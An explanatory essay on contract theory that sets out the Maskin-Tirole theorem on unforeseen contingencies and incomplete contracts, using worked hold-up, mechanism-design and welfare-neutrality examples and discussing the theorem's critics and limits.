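# Do Unforeseen Contingencies Make Contracts Incomplete? The Irrelevance Theorem and Its Critics

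## Why contracts have gaps and why the gaps matter

In economics, an incomplete contract is an agreement whose terms don't vary with future events as fully as the parties would like. A supply agreement might fix a price for ten years but leave open what the supplier owes if the customer's needs change. Economists began to model such gaps formally in the 1980s, mainly to explain why firms own assets when they could contract with other owners instead. Oliver Hart, an economist at Harvard, shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for that work. The usual, common-sense explanation for the gaps was that nobody can foresee or describe everything that might happen. Then Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, proved that under stated conditions this inability leaves rational parties no worse off. The parties must be able to forecast their possible payoffs,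 meaning what each outcome would be worth to them in money or utility. Economists still disagree about how much the result tells us about real contracts.

A state, or contingency, is a full description of how the uncertain facts turned out. In Maskin and Tirole's formal definition, a complete contract is a function that assigns to every possible state one of the actions feasible in that state. For example, it might specify the grade of coal to be delivered, and the price, if the boiler turns out to need clean coal. Hart (2017), in his Nobel lecture *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a complete contract more simply as one that covers everything that can ever happen. Even under a complete contract, one party may know things the other does not, or shirk unseen, and the contract has to deal with this through rewards and penalties.

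Real agreements leave much unspecified. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of the US State Department, whose stated objective is to promote the country's long-range security and well-being, with no mention of the contingencies that ought to shape its choices. He also cites his own agreement to give the lecture behind that paper, which he made without anyone defining what a proper lecture on the subject would contain. But Tirole calls a simple agreement only "apparently incomplete" if it delivers the outcome the parties want, out of all those they could feasibly reach.

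### Three reasons for gaps

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin 2002) lists the reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts. A court may be unable to verify the facts a clause would depend on. The parties may be unable to foresee or describe a contingency, or they may foresee it but find it too expensive to write down.

A fact is observable if the parties know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or whoever else enforces the contract. A buyer and a seller who have worked together for years may both know what a component is worth to the buyer. But if the contract ties the price to that value, each has a reason to lie about it, and a judge cannot tell whom to believe. Tirole points out that when economists call a fact "observable but nonverifiable," they often also assume, without saying so, that the parties have no procedure for getting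 the truth out of each other.

Research provides the clearest example of a contingency that the parties can't describe in advance. They can't specify an invention that the research is meant to discover, but they can describe it easily once it exists. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built their model on this asymmetry. In their model, it is prohibitively difficult to specify beforehand how production should respond to each of the many possible states. Afterwards, the few aspects that matter become clear, and the parties can bargain over them at no cost. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, also assumed that specifying all the relevant contingencies is often impracticable.

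Maskin accepts that writing terms is costly but sets this cost aside because, he argues, economists have no widely accepted way to measure it. Later work addressed that cost and the related cost of thinking through contingencies.

Almost no economist denies that contracts are incomplete. The dispute is about whether the parties' inability to foresee and describe every state in advance makes them worse off, holding the court's powers fixed. Maskin concludes that it does not in the models economists were using, but he adds that facts a court cannot verify may still keep the parties from the best conceivable outcome.

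"Unforeseen" can mean two things, and the difference matters here. A seller may be unable to describe the product she will eventually make but still have a fair idea of what it could be worth. Or she may be unaware of a possibility, in which case she assigns it no probability and may be unable to forecast payoffs.

### Hold-up

Gaps in a contract do harm when the parties are deciding how far to commit themselves to each other, even if they can always bargain once the facts are in. In most of these models, every worthwhile trade still takes place after that later bargain.

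Hart's example is a power plant that might be built next to a coal mine. The owners sign a long-term contract for coal, but coal can contain many impurities and they cannot say in advance which will matter. Ten years later it turns out to be ash. Coal with a high ash content is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and the contract permits the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can now charge a lot to switch to cleaner coal, because hauling coal from anywhere else would cost the plant too much. Neither owner foresaw the ash, but the plant's owner could foresee that some gap in the contract would give the mine's owner this kind of power, and so might build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport every year. Economists call it hold-up when a party invests too little in a relationship because it expects the other side to bargain away part of the return.

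A numerical version of Maskin's model shows the size of the loss. A seller and a buyer plan to trade one unit of a good that does not exist yet. The seller spends e1 on research, which makes the good worth v = 40 + 10√e1 to the buyer. The buyer spends e2 on developing an input for the seller, which makes the seller's production cost c = 30 − 6√e2. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments cooperative because they directly benefit the other party, unlike selfish investments, which directly benefit the investor. Both parties will eventually observe v and c, but no one can prove these figures, or the spending behind them, in court.

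It pays to raise spending until one more unit of money adds just one unit of surplus. The seller's research reaches that point at e1 = 25, which makes the good worth 90. The buyer's input reaches it at e2 = 9, which lowers the production cost to 12. Total surplus is then 90 − 12 − 25 − 9 = 44, which is the first best, the largest total the two could reach.

With a complete contract, both parties would invest efficiently. In Maskin's example, the contract describes the good that results from efficient research and the input that results from efficient development, and it sets a fine for anyone who delivers something else. Fines above 25 for the seller and above 9 for the buyer are enough, since neither could save more than that by skimping. At a price of 59, each party ends up with 22.

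Now suppose they cannot describe the good or the input, so they sign no contract and split v − c equally when they trade. The seller pays for all of the research but collects half of what it adds, so she maximises 5√e1 − e1 and spends 6.25. The buyer likewise maximises 3√e2 − e2 and spends 2.25. The good is worth 65 and costs 21 to produce, which leaves a total surplus of 35.5 after the investments. If the seller raised her spending to 25, she would spend another 18.75 and add 25 to the value of the good. The pair would gain, but she would not, because she would keep only 12.5 of the added value. The seller ends with 15.75 and the buyer with 19.75, whereas the complete contract gave them 22 each.

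An incomplete contract can be worse than no contract. If the parties sign a contract that binds them to trade at a price of 35 but doesn't describe what they are trading, each would bear the full cost of investing and receive none of the benefit. Neither would invest, and the surplus would fall to 10.

The underinvestment result depends on timing, because it assumes that the parties invest once and then bargain. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and found that sufficiently patient parties need not underinvest. A missing contract therefore doesn't always lead to hold-up, though most of the theory discussed here assumes that the parties invest only once, before bargaining.

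### Looking ahead, and writing a procedure into the contract

The figures 6.25 and 2.25 come from reasoning backwards. Each party works out how the final bargain will divide the surplus, then chooses the investment that maximizes its expected payoff. Economists call this method dynamic programming, and models of incomplete contracts assume that the parties can use it. The seller in the example does not need to know what the good will look like, but she must know that its value will be 40 + 10√e1. If the outcome were uncertain, she would need to know the probability of each possible value. Tirole observes that, when they sign, the parties must therefore at least understand how their contract and investments affect their payoffs.

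The parties might use that knowledge to write a different kind of contract, one that sets up a mechanism, or message game. In a mechanism, the parties make announcements once the facts are known, and the announcements determine trade and payments. Auctions and option contracts are familiar examples of similar procedures. A mechanism needs no description of the good, because it only has to specify who may announce what and what follows from each announcement.

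To predict how people will play a mechanism, economists usually look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every party acts optimally at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. Suppose the contract lets the seller make one final offer, which the buyer can only accept or refuse. The buyer may vow to refuse any price above 50. But if the good is worth 90 to him and the seller asks just under 90, he gains a little by accepting and nothing by refusing, so he accepts. The seller knows this and ignores the vow. She collects all of v − c, so she has an incentive to spend the efficient 25 on research.

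Hart uses the same device to give the power plant all the bargaining power, but notes that the mine's manager then gains nothing from cutting costs. The example has the same flaw, because whether the buyer or the seller makes the final offer, the other spends nothing.

| What the parties agree in advance | Seller spends | Buyer spends | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions, backed by fines | 25 | 9 | 44 |
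| Nothing, with an equal split afterwards | 6.25 | 2.25 | 35.5 |
| The seller makes a final offer | 25 | 0 | 35 |
| The buyer makes a final offer | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| A price of 35 and no description | 0 | 0 | 10 |

To do better, a mechanism has to give both parties the full return on their own spending at once, which means getting them to reveal v and c truthfully. That requires penalties, but if a fine on one party goes to the other, the other may try to trigger it. One way around this is to use the parties' attitudes to risk. A risk-averse person prefers a sure 50 to a coin toss between 0 and 100, whereas a risk-neutral person is indifferent. Maskin therefore replaces the fine with a coin toss in which the offender either pays the other party a large sum or receives the same sum from them. Because the toss pays zero on average, it punishes a risk-averse offender without benefiting a risk-neutral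 counterpart.

### Ownership as a way of filling gaps

Gaps in contracts became more than a technical matter when economists based a theory of the firm on them. Hart recalls wondering, while visiting Sanford Grossman in Chicago in the summer of 1983, why one firm would ever buy another when it could do business with that firm by contract. After ten intense days, they concluded that if a contract has gaps, someone must have the right to decide about whatever is missing, and that person is the owner. Grossman and Hart separate the specific rights listed in a contract from the residual rights, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. If a publisher and a printer agree on a print run and the book then sells unexpectedly well, whoever owns the press decides about a second run.

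The owner's right to say no improves the owner's bargaining position, which affects who invests. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrate this with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a luxury yacht. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give him 80, which is less than his cost, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can replace the skipper and split the 240 between themselves. The chef then gets 120, so he learns.

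Ownership has drawbacks for the same reason. A mine manager who sells the mine to the power plant needs the new owner's permission to try an idea and expects to lose part of the gain, so the manager comes up with fewer ideas. Grossman and Hart could explain both why firms merge and why they stop merging, which earlier writers had struggled to do. Hart and others later applied the reasoning to corporate debt, venture capital and the choice between public and private prisons.

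The theory depends on these gaps. Hart says that if the parties can write a complete contract, ownership is irrelevant, because the contract already settles every decision. Ownership is also irrelevant if a mechanism can achieve the same result as a complete contract, since the chef would then learn to cook no matter who owned the yacht. The reason for the gaps therefore mattered a great deal, and critics challenged it early. Hart and Moore acknowledged in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the theory had been under attack for its lack of rigorous foundations almost since its inception.

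Maskin called the theory's insights about ownership valuable. But he and Tirole found it hard to accept its assumption that someone who cannot describe a future product can still calculate, before investing in it, the expected payoff from every level of investment.

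## Maskin and Tirole: forecasting payoffs is enough

The models that Maskin and Tirole criticised assumed that people can forecast the payoffs from a product they cannot describe. Maskin and Tirole therefore accepted this assumption without trying to prove it, and argued that such people could use their forecasts to write better contracts than the models allowed.

Maskin and Tirole saw an inconsistency in the standard model. The modeller explains why the contract is so simple by assuming that the parties cannot foresee or describe the possible states, but explains why they underinvest by assuming that they can work out the expected payoff from every investment under every contract they might sign. Hart's story of the power plant needs both assumptions.

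The two assumptions are logically consistent, since someone can know that the coal will cause trouble without knowing what the trouble will be. But an owner who knows how much money is at stake can use that knowledge both to choose the site and to write the contract, and the models allowed the owner to use it only to choose the site. Tirole concludes that for rational parties contingencies are "never unforeseen" and at worst indescribable. A contingency is indescribable if the parties cannot specify it in advance, though they may know the payoffs it could bring.

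### A contract for an unknown invention

A research contract, adapted from Tirole with invented numbers, shows how little a contract may need to describe. A firm hires a research unit to look for an invention that would be worth 100 to the firm. Nobody can say beforehand what the invention will be. The unit can raise its chance of success to e through effort that costs it 100e², and the firm cannot observe the effort. The first-best chance of success is one half, which gives an expected surplus of 50 − 25 = 25. But the unit has no money, so the firm cannot fine it for failing or sell it the project, and can only offer a reward for success.

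If the parties could describe the invention, the firm would promise 50 for it. A larger reward would buy more effort but leave the firm too little of the gain. At 50, the unit chooses a one-quarter chance of success, and the expected surplus is 25 − 6.25 = 18.75.

Now suppose that they cannot describe the invention. They can still agree that the unit will describe a technique when the research is over, and that the firm may then take it for 50 or refuse it and pay nothing. The firm will take a technique worth 100 and refuse a worthless one, so the unit earns 50 exactly when it succeeds. It makes the same effort as before, and the expected surplus is again 18.75. (The contract also bars the parties from striking any other deal afterwards, a clause that critics of the theorem would attack.)

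Both versions fall short of 25 because the effort is still hidden and the unit is still poor. Under the theorem, the parties lose nothing more by being unable to describe the states, but, as Maskin cautions, they may still not reach the first best.

### Getting the truth out of the parties

The firm had nothing to gain by lying, because everyone knew that a working invention would be worth exactly 100. When the value can vary and only the parties can observe it, the contract must also give them a reason to report it truthfully, since they would otherwise gain by misstating it.

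Implementation theory, a branch of economics, studies how to do this. The obvious method is to ask both parties what happened, carry out the matching outcome if they agree, and punish both if they don't. Both telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is both telling the same lie. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, got rid of the unwanted equilibria by adding stages. One party makes a claim, and if the other challenges it, the first must choose between two options. The options are set so that the first party would choose one if the claim was true and the other if it was false.

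They concluded that almost any rule linking outcomes to states can work in this way if the parties have money or a similar good to divide. The mechanism needs only three stages and often works with just two parties. However, they declined to rely on cases where the possible states are too complicated to write down in advance, because the mechanism itself might have to list them. Maskin and Tirole took up those cases.

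Maskin's 2002 paper contains a simpler mechanism that works for the seller and buyer whose good does not exist yet. With efficient spending of 25 and 9, the good is worth 90 to him and costs her 12 to make. They sign a contract with these steps, to follow once both know the true figures:

1. The seller reports her cost, and the buyer reports what the good is worth to him.
2. The seller may challenge the buyer's report. If she does, he pays her a fine f, and she gives him a choice between no trade and trade at a price she names. If he chooses as a person with his reported value would choose, the challenge fails, and she pays a fine of 2f to an outsider. Either way, his choice takes effect and the procedure ends.
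3. If the seller has not made a challenge, the buyer may challenge her report in the same way.
4. If neither makes a challenge, they trade at a price equal to the reported value plus the reported cost, minus 43.

With truthful reports, the price is 90 + 12 − 43 = 59. The seller nets 59 − 12 − 25 = 22 and the buyer nets 90 − 59 − 9 = 22, the same as under the complete contract.

Suppose the buyer reports 70 instead, which would cut the price to 39 if the seller did not challenge the report. She challenges it and offers him a choice between no trade and trade at 80. A buyer who valued the good at 70 would refuse to pay 80. This buyer values it at 90, so he gains 10 by accepting, and his acceptance shows that he lied. He pays the fine f whichever option he takes, so his choice depends only on what the good is worth to him.

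With f set at 100, the two of them end up with the following amounts, before subtracting what they spent on research and development.

| What happens when the good is worth 90 and costs 12 | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully and neither challenges | 31 | 47 |
| The buyer reports 70 and the seller lets it pass | 51 | 27 |
| The buyer reports 70, and the seller challenges and names a price of 80 | −90 | 168 |
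| The buyer reports 90, and the seller challenges anyway and names a price of 89 | −99 | −23 |

The last row shows why the seller must face a fine too. She challenges a truthful report of 90, and the challenge fails because the buyer accepts a price of 89, as an honest buyer would. Without the fine of 2f, she could challenge every truthful report, collect f, and sell at just under 90 instead of 59. With it, she loses f on balance, which outweighs her price gain of almost 31 if f is at least 31. The buyer could gain more from a false challenge, by buying at just over 12 instead of 59. A fine f of 47 or more deters both of them.

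The 2f payment has to go to an outsider. If it went to the buyer, he could lie, refuse the trade at 80, and collect 200 because the seller's challenge had "failed," while giving up 10. But the two parties would rather share that money than give it away, so they have a reason to renegotiate, which threatens the mechanism.

The mechanism also relies on the seller ignoring empty threats. The buyer could report 70 and threaten to refuse any trade after a challenge, but refusing would cost him 10 and the seller 268. A buyer who cares only about his own payoff would therefore trade. An angry buyer might still refuse, and experimenters have since studied how people behave in games like this one.

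Since both parties expect truthful reports, they can work out in advance how the price will respond to their investments. The seller will receive v + c − 43 and pay c to produce the good, so her production cost cancels out and her payoff is v − 43 − e1. She keeps all the value that her research adds to the good, so she spends 25. The buyer's payoff is v − (v + c − 43) − e2, or 43 − c − e2. He keeps all the savings from his input, so he spends 9. Total surplus is 44, compared with 35.5 without a contract.

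The 43 affects only how they divide the surplus. Any number between 40.75 and 49.25 would leave both better off than signing nothing.

The parties can achieve the first best here because the investments determine v and c with certainty. Maskin points out that if chance also affected v and c, the parties would ordinarily fall short of the first best, even if they could describe every state. A court could not tell whether a disappointing product was due to bad luck or too little research.

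### Numbers in place of descriptions

In this simple version, the parties already know that they will trade one unit of some good, and Maskin assumes that the court can observe directly whether the seller has delivered the right one. The 1999 construction assumes less, since the parties may not know what they will be choosing among, and the contract must refer to things they cannot yet describe.

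Maskin and Tirole define a state by its set of feasible actions and its payoff functions, which give each action's value to each party. When the parties sign, they cannot name the actions, but they can number them. Suppose they know that three products may turn out to be feasible, worth 90, 60 and 20 to the buyer and costing the seller 12, 10 and 5. They can call these products 1, 2 and 3 and write down the payoffs for each number. They can match each number to a real product only once the state has occurred. Maskin and Tirole call this matching a "deciphering key."

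A number-based contract specifies the parties' payoffs and leaves the physical actions for later. For the list of payoffs above, it might prescribe product 1 at a price of 59, and for another list, a different product number and price. The contract can include an instruction such as "carry out the action that the seller has proposed," but not "deliver the higher-quality good," because nobody can describe that physical property yet.

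Maskin and Tirole compare this to a 1953 result by Kenneth Arrow. In principle, traders could insure themselves against every risk by buying each good separately for each possible state, for example umbrellas to be delivered only if it rains. With 50 goods and 100 states, that would require 5,000 markets. Arrow showed that traders can do as well with securities that each pay money in one state, then buy goods in ordinary markets once they know which state has occurred. This takes 100 securities and 50 markets for goods. The securities correspond to the number-based contract, and the later purchases correspond to filling in the physical details.

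Maskin and Tirole call the analogy rough. One important difference is that Arrow's securities pay out according to which state has occurred, so everyone must be able to agree on the state, whereas in a contract between two parties the court can verify neither the payoffs nor the deciphering key. Each party may also want to misreport them.

To deal with this, Maskin and Tirole first construct a mechanism for a convenient case. Each party's payoff is the value of the action plus or minus money, fines can be as large as necessary, and "no trade" is always feasible. Either party can move first. If the seller does, she announces the whole state: which products are feasible, what each is worth to the buyer, what each costs her, and which product goes with which number. The buyer can accept, in which case they do what the contract prescribes for the announced state. Or he can challenge her, in which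 case she pays him a large penalty P. He has three grounds for a challenge:

- **The list of products.** He shows the court a feasible product that she left out, or an infeasible one that she included. The two then do not trade.
- **Her costs.** Suppose she claims that product 1 costs her 20 to make when it really costs 12. He makes her choose between producing it for nothing and paying 16 to produce nothing. A seller with a cost of 20 would pay the 16. She prefers to produce, which shows that her cost is lower than she claimed. If his challenge fails, he pays 2P to an outsider.
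- **His values.** He announces what the products are really worth to him and hands the penalty P to an outsider, so that he can't profit from quibbling. The seller can let his correction stand, and the contract then applies to the corrected values. But he may be lying about himself, so she can also counter-challenge. He then pays P to her and has to make the same kind of choice that she would face over her costs.

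If P is large enough, the seller does best to announce the true state, and the buyer then does best to accept, so nobody pays a penalty. The possibility of a challenge affects their choices only because both parties know how it would end.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 does not require unlimited fines or the assumption that payoffs are a simple sum of value and money. It starts from a complete contract that the parties would write if they could describe every state. This contract must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. It must also be welfare-neutral, meaning that it gives the same utilities in any two states that differ only in features irrelevant to preferences.

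Two technical assumptions make it possible to reward and punish the parties. First, the parties must be able to describe in advance a fallback, such as not trading, that is feasible in every state and that both like less than what the contract gives them. Second, the payments in the fallback and in the contract must be strictly within the feasible limits, so that it is always possible to give either party a little more or less. If a party is already at the limit, for example because the law protects it from paying more than it owns, the parties can still come as close as they like to the intended outcome.

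Maskin and Tirole show that, under these conditions, some mechanism gives the parties the same utilities in every state as the complete contract would, even though they cannot describe the states when they sign. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the mechanism yields these utilities.

The theorem also assumes that both parties learn the state when it occurs, start with the same beliefs about how likely each set of payoffs is, and can commit themselves not to renegotiate. Finally, it assumes that a court can check afterwards whether a particular action is feasible. This last assumption is important because, if a court could not tell whether "product 2" on the seller's list could really be made, the buyer could not prove that the list was false. Maskin and Tirole took the assumption from the literature they were criticising, so contributors to that literature could hardly object to it, but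 someone who doubts that courts are so competent could still reject it.

On another point, Maskin and Tirole made their task harder. Their benchmark is a complete contract enforced by a court that can verify even the parties' payoffs. The number-based contract has to do equally well with a court that can't verify them.

In the proof, the parties can leave the design of the final mechanism until after the state has occurred. The contract tells the first party to list the feasible actions at that point and propose a mechanism for choosing among them. The second party can accept, or can try to show that the list is wrong or that the mechanism has an equilibrium with the wrong payoffs. A successful objector may choose any feasible outcome, while a failed objection leaves both parties worse off than the fallback would. Since the actions can be described by the time the first party proposes a mechanism,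 the problem is now the ordinary one that Moore and Repullo had already solved. Maskin and Tirole use that result to show that a suitable mechanism always exists.

The assumption that both parties learn everything about the state is stronger than necessary. Maskin and Tirole conjectured that describing states in advance would still make no difference if each party had private information when they trade. *Indescribability and its irrelevance for contractual incompleteness* (Kunimoto, 2010) proved this for parties who have the same information when they sign. *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage* (Kunimoto, 2008) had already shown that indescribability can matter if they have different information when they sign. The theorem therefore does not cover a seller who privately knows at signing that her research is going badly.

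### Would anyone sign such a contract?

The mechanism requires someone to announce the state after it has occurred. Describing that one state is easier than describing every possible state beforehand, but Maskin and Tirole admit that it may still be formidable. They therefore add two short stages before the full mechanism. The seller first proposes a single product and a price. If the buyer accepts, the process ends there. If he refuses, he pays a small fee to an outsider, and he and the seller go through the full mechanism.

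In the example, the seller offers the good for 59. If the fee is 1 and she asks for 65, the buyer will refuse, because under the full mechanism he would pay only 60, the price of 59 plus the fee. She can't get more than 60, and a smaller fee brings that limit closer to 59. In equilibrium, one party makes an offer, the other accepts it, and neither has to describe the state. Maskin and Tirole call this property parsimony. They also sketch a version for cases in which nobody could list all the feasible actions even afterwards. In that version, the buyer can pay a small fee to ask which action a particular number stands for, or which number belongs to a particular action.

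Parsimony weakens the possible objection that real trades look nothing like a game of challenges and counter-challenges, because trades under this contract would not look like one either. But the contract would still have to set out the penalties, the order of moves and the payoffs to be delivered in each case. The parties would also need to understand all of it, because the offer of 59 depends on the threat behind it.

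Maskin and Tirole expected readers to dismiss their mechanisms as "hopelessly 'unrealistic'" and thought this criticism misguided. The mechanisms are meant to establish which outcomes rational parties could reach by contract, and Maskin and Tirole do not claim that anyone uses such mechanisms or should. The mechanisms are complicated partly because they have to work in very general settings. Moore and Repullo had said much the same about their own general mechanisms, whose strategies they called "unconvincingly rich."

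Maskin also argues that if familiar procedures such as auctions and options perform worse than his mechanism, someone could make money by offering a better one. He considers it an important open question why nobody has done so.

This reply is convincing against the explanation that Maskin and Tirole set out to criticise. A lawyer might object that no company would sign such a contract, because its managers would find it baffling or make mistakes when playing it. The lawyer may well be right. If so, contracts have gaps because of complexity or human error, rather than because the future is hard to describe. Maskin and Tirole draw this conclusion themselves. They say that the better response to their theorems would be to call for a weaker form of rationality, though they add that economists had made little progress in modelling one.

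The reply does much less to show that real companies lose nothing when they can't describe the future, and neither Maskin nor Tirole insists that it does. Tirole says the result may be more a challenge to modelling than a description of what happens. Maskin concedes that he has relied very heavily on people's ability to foresee their payoffs, and that this may be too much to expect of them in reality.

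The theorem had a large effect as a challenge to modelling. According to VoxEU, it is why nearly all of Hart's recent work leaves aside the theory of residual control rights that made him famous.

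## Where the theorem stops by its authors' own account

The theorem covers only welfare-neutral contracts, and Maskin and Tirole give examples of sensible contracts that fail this condition. In those cases, parties who cannot describe the future lose something, even if they forecast their payoffs perfectly and never renegotiate.

The exact definition of welfare neutrality starts from pairs of states. Two states, A and B, are equivalent if one can pair each action x in A with an action x′ in B so that, for each party and any amount of money,

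utility of x in A = α × (utility of x′ in B) + β.

The numbers α and β can differ between the parties, but α must be positive. Scaling and shifting utilities doesn't change anyone's choices. If everything is worth 3 more to the buyer in A than in B, he will accept and refuse the same offers in both, including gambles. A welfare-neutral contract gives each party utilities in A and B that fit the same formula, so this buyer would end up 3 better off in A.

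### Why a mechanism needs this condition

The earlier mechanism exposed a false report by offering the buyer a choice that depended on what the good was really worth to him. No such test can distinguish two equivalent states. The contract cannot mention physical features, so the parties have the same moves in both states and rank the results the same way. The two states therefore have the same equilibria, and a mechanism can reveal only facts that still affect someone's preferences when the parties play it.

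Tirole gives the example of an employee who once did the firm a service that nobody measured and that no longer affects anyone's payoff. Both sides remember it. If a contract required them both to report on it, they could agree to lie, and no challenge could expose them.

### When the condition costs nothing

Parties can often replace a contract that isn't welfare-neutral with one that is. Suppose a contract pays a supplier 60 for a blue part and 40 for a red one. Nobody cares about the colour, and chance makes it blue or red with equal probability. The parties could instead toss a fair coin to decide between 60 and 40. When they sign, each faces the same gamble as under the original contract.

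Maskin and Tirole's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which a replacement like this always exists. For any complete contract, there is then a welfare-neutral one that gives both parties the same expected utilities, whatever they invest. It requires two things:

- **Stable ratios of the marginal utilities of money.** The marginal utility of money is what one more unit of it is worth to a party. The ratio between the two parties' marginal utilities must be the same in any two equivalent states, which means that both parties have the same α in the formula above.
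- **Unidentified effort.** If one of two equivalent states has occurred, the odds that it was A rather than B must not depend on what the parties invested. Finding out which one occurred then reveals nothing about their investments.

The proof shows why the replacement needs both conditions. Let p be the probability of A, given that either A or B has occurred. In either state, the new contract gives the outcome that the old contract intended for A with probability αp/(αp + 1 − p), and otherwise gives the one intended for B. If the parties had different values of α, each would need a different probability. If effort changed p, the right probability would depend on effort, which a court cannot observe.

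Both conditions hold for the supplier's parts as long as the colour is a matter of chance and doesn't change how much a unit of money is worth to either party.

Tirole points out that the conditions are stronger than necessary. If a court could not tell A from B, the parties lose nothing by being unable to describe them. Without renegotiation, indescribability does harm only if a court could have distinguished two equivalent states and the parties would have wanted different payoffs in them, for example to insure each other or to strengthen incentives.

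### Insurance against opposite shocks

Maskin and Tirole's insurance example has two risk-averse parties and two equally likely states. In one state the first party loses δ and the second gains δ, and in the other the reverse happens. The parties must then choose between a hedge, which cancels both shocks, and a gamble, which doubles them. Each party gets utility −e^(−c) from an income of c, so its attitude to a given risk does not depend on its wealth.

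If the parties can describe the actions, they agree to hedge in both states. Each then has an income of 0 for certain and a utility of −1.

If they can't, they know only that there will be two actions and that each party will prefer a different one. The unlucky party will want the hedge, and the lucky one will want the gamble. But no mechanism can reveal who was unlucky, because with exponential utility the two behave identically. An unlucky party chooses between 0 and −2δ, and a lucky one between 2δ and 0, so either way one action yields 2δ more than the other.

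The contract can therefore only set the probability that the first party gets its preferred action, and this probability must be the same in both states. If it is one half, each party receives 0 with probability 1/2, 2δ with probability 1/4 and −2δ with probability 1/4. When δ is 1, this is as bad for each party as a certain loss of about 0.87. Any other probability makes one party better off and the other worse off.

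This example violates the condition on marginal utilities. Money is worth more to whichever party was unlucky, so the ratio of the parties' marginal utilities changes from one state to the other. Insurance is valuable for the same reason.

Tirole gives a simpler version in which one person's income will be either high or low and nobody else can observe it directly. If the contract can describe the states that bring a low income, and a court can verify them, other people can insure this person. Otherwise they can't, so a contract is worth nothing. Tirole compares this to a case in which the parties can describe both states but don't know which of them brings the low income.

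### Rewarding work

Another of Maskin and Tirole's examples involves no risk. A worker chooses whether to work or shirk. Two actions are then available, and those that follow working are physically different from those that follow shirking. The worker's payoffs already include the cost of working, which is 1.

| What the worker did, and the action chosen afterwards | Employer | Worker |
|---|---|---|
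| Worked, action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worked, action 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Shirked, action 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shirked, action 2 | 2 | 5 |

If the parties can describe the actions in advance, the contract prescribes action 2 if the worker works and action 1 if he shirks. He gets 4 by working and 2 by shirking, so he works, and the payoffs are (5, 4).

If the parties cannot describe the actions, the two states are equivalent, because work adds 3 to both of the employer's payoffs and takes 1 from both of the worker's, which affects nobody's choice between the actions. A contract that leads to action 2 after work must then also lead to action 2 after shirking. The worker would get 4 by working and 5 by shirking, so he shirks. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because shirking always leaves him 1 better off. The employer can get at most 2 instead of 5.

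Different actions are feasible in the two states, so a court that can check feasibility can tell whether the worker worked. The describable contract therefore does not require the court to measure payoffs. The parties lack only a way to name the actions when they sign.

The version of the mechanism for parties who could not list all the feasible actions even afterwards fails if this example is changed slightly. Suppose there are infinitely many actions. If the worker works, half of the actions give the worker 1 and the employer 5, and the other half give them 0 and 4. If the worker shirks, a third give the worker 2 and the employer 3, and the rest give them 1 and 2. The proportions differ, so the states are not equivalent, and the main theorem's condition allows a contract that rewards work. But proving the proportions would require specifying infinitely many actions. Maskin and Tirole therefore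 impose a stronger form of welfare neutrality on this version, and any contract that satisfies it leads this worker to shirk.

### The blue widget

In the last of these examples, a risk-averse worker makes a widget, and working makes high quality more likely. The widget comes out blue if he worked and red if he shirked. Nobody cares about the colour itself, but it reveals his effort. If the contract can mention colour, it can pay him a fixed amount for a blue widget and nothing for a red one, so that he works and bears no risk.

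If the parties cannot foresee the colours, his pay has to depend on quality, and he bears the risk that quality is low even when he works. To illustrate the resulting loss with invented figures, suppose that his utility is the square root of his pay, minus 1 if he works, and that he could get a utility of 9 elsewhere. Working raises the chance of high quality from 50% to 60%.

With the colour in the contract, a payment of 100 is enough, because its square root is 10 and he has 9 left after the cost of working. Without it, the cheapest contract that makes working worthwhile pays him 196 for high quality and 16 for low quality. His expected utility is still 9, but the buyer pays 124 on average. The extra 24 compensates him for a risk that including the colour would have removed.

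These figures are for the case where a court can verify quality. Maskin and Tirole note that if it can't, the parties must sometimes forgo the trade when quality is low, which adds another cost.

### Ordinary performance pay

Performance pay, one of the main subjects of contract theory, also violates welfare neutrality. In the standard model, a principal cannot see how much effort an agent exerts, so the contract ties the agent's pay to the resulting profit. No decision remains once the profit has come in. If the principal is risk-neutral or has exponential utility, her preferences over further payments do not depend on the profit, so all levels of profit are equivalent states. A welfare-neutral contract would therefore have to pay the agent the same at every level of profit, and the agent would have no reason to exert effort.

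Maskin and Tirole conclude that the parties must be able to describe such performance measures in advance, since no mechanism could elicit them afterwards. Tirole adds that describing a measure isn't enough if nobody knows how it relates to effort. For example, a contract could tie a manager's pay to next year's customer complaints, but it would give her no incentive if nobody knew whether better service would raise or lower the number of complaints.

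This is consistent with the research contract described earlier, which rewarded a research unit for an invention that nobody could describe. The firm in that contract still had to decide whether to buy, and its willingness to pay 50 showed that the invention worked. If the firm had owned every invention from the start, it could have used this one for free and claimed it was worthless. In Tirole's model, a research unit earns no reward for succeeding when its employer owns its inventions in advance. Parties who cannot describe good performance can sometimes still pay for it, if they leave open a decision that depends on how good the performance was.

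In practice, employers and courts do reward people for past services that no longer affect anyone's payoff. Tirole suggests they want a reputation for fairness. The past service then does affect the preferences of whoever gives the reward. Tirole is not satisfied with this answer, because a full theory would have to include all the future dealings of everyone involved, some with people they have not met yet.

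### Do the models satisfy the conditions?

Maskin and Tirole say that virtually all the models they know of in the incomplete-contracts literature satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2, but in their introduction they say only that "most" do. In his survey, Tirole says the conditions "often" hold and calls them "not innocuous," while Maskin later wrote that they "nearly always" hold.

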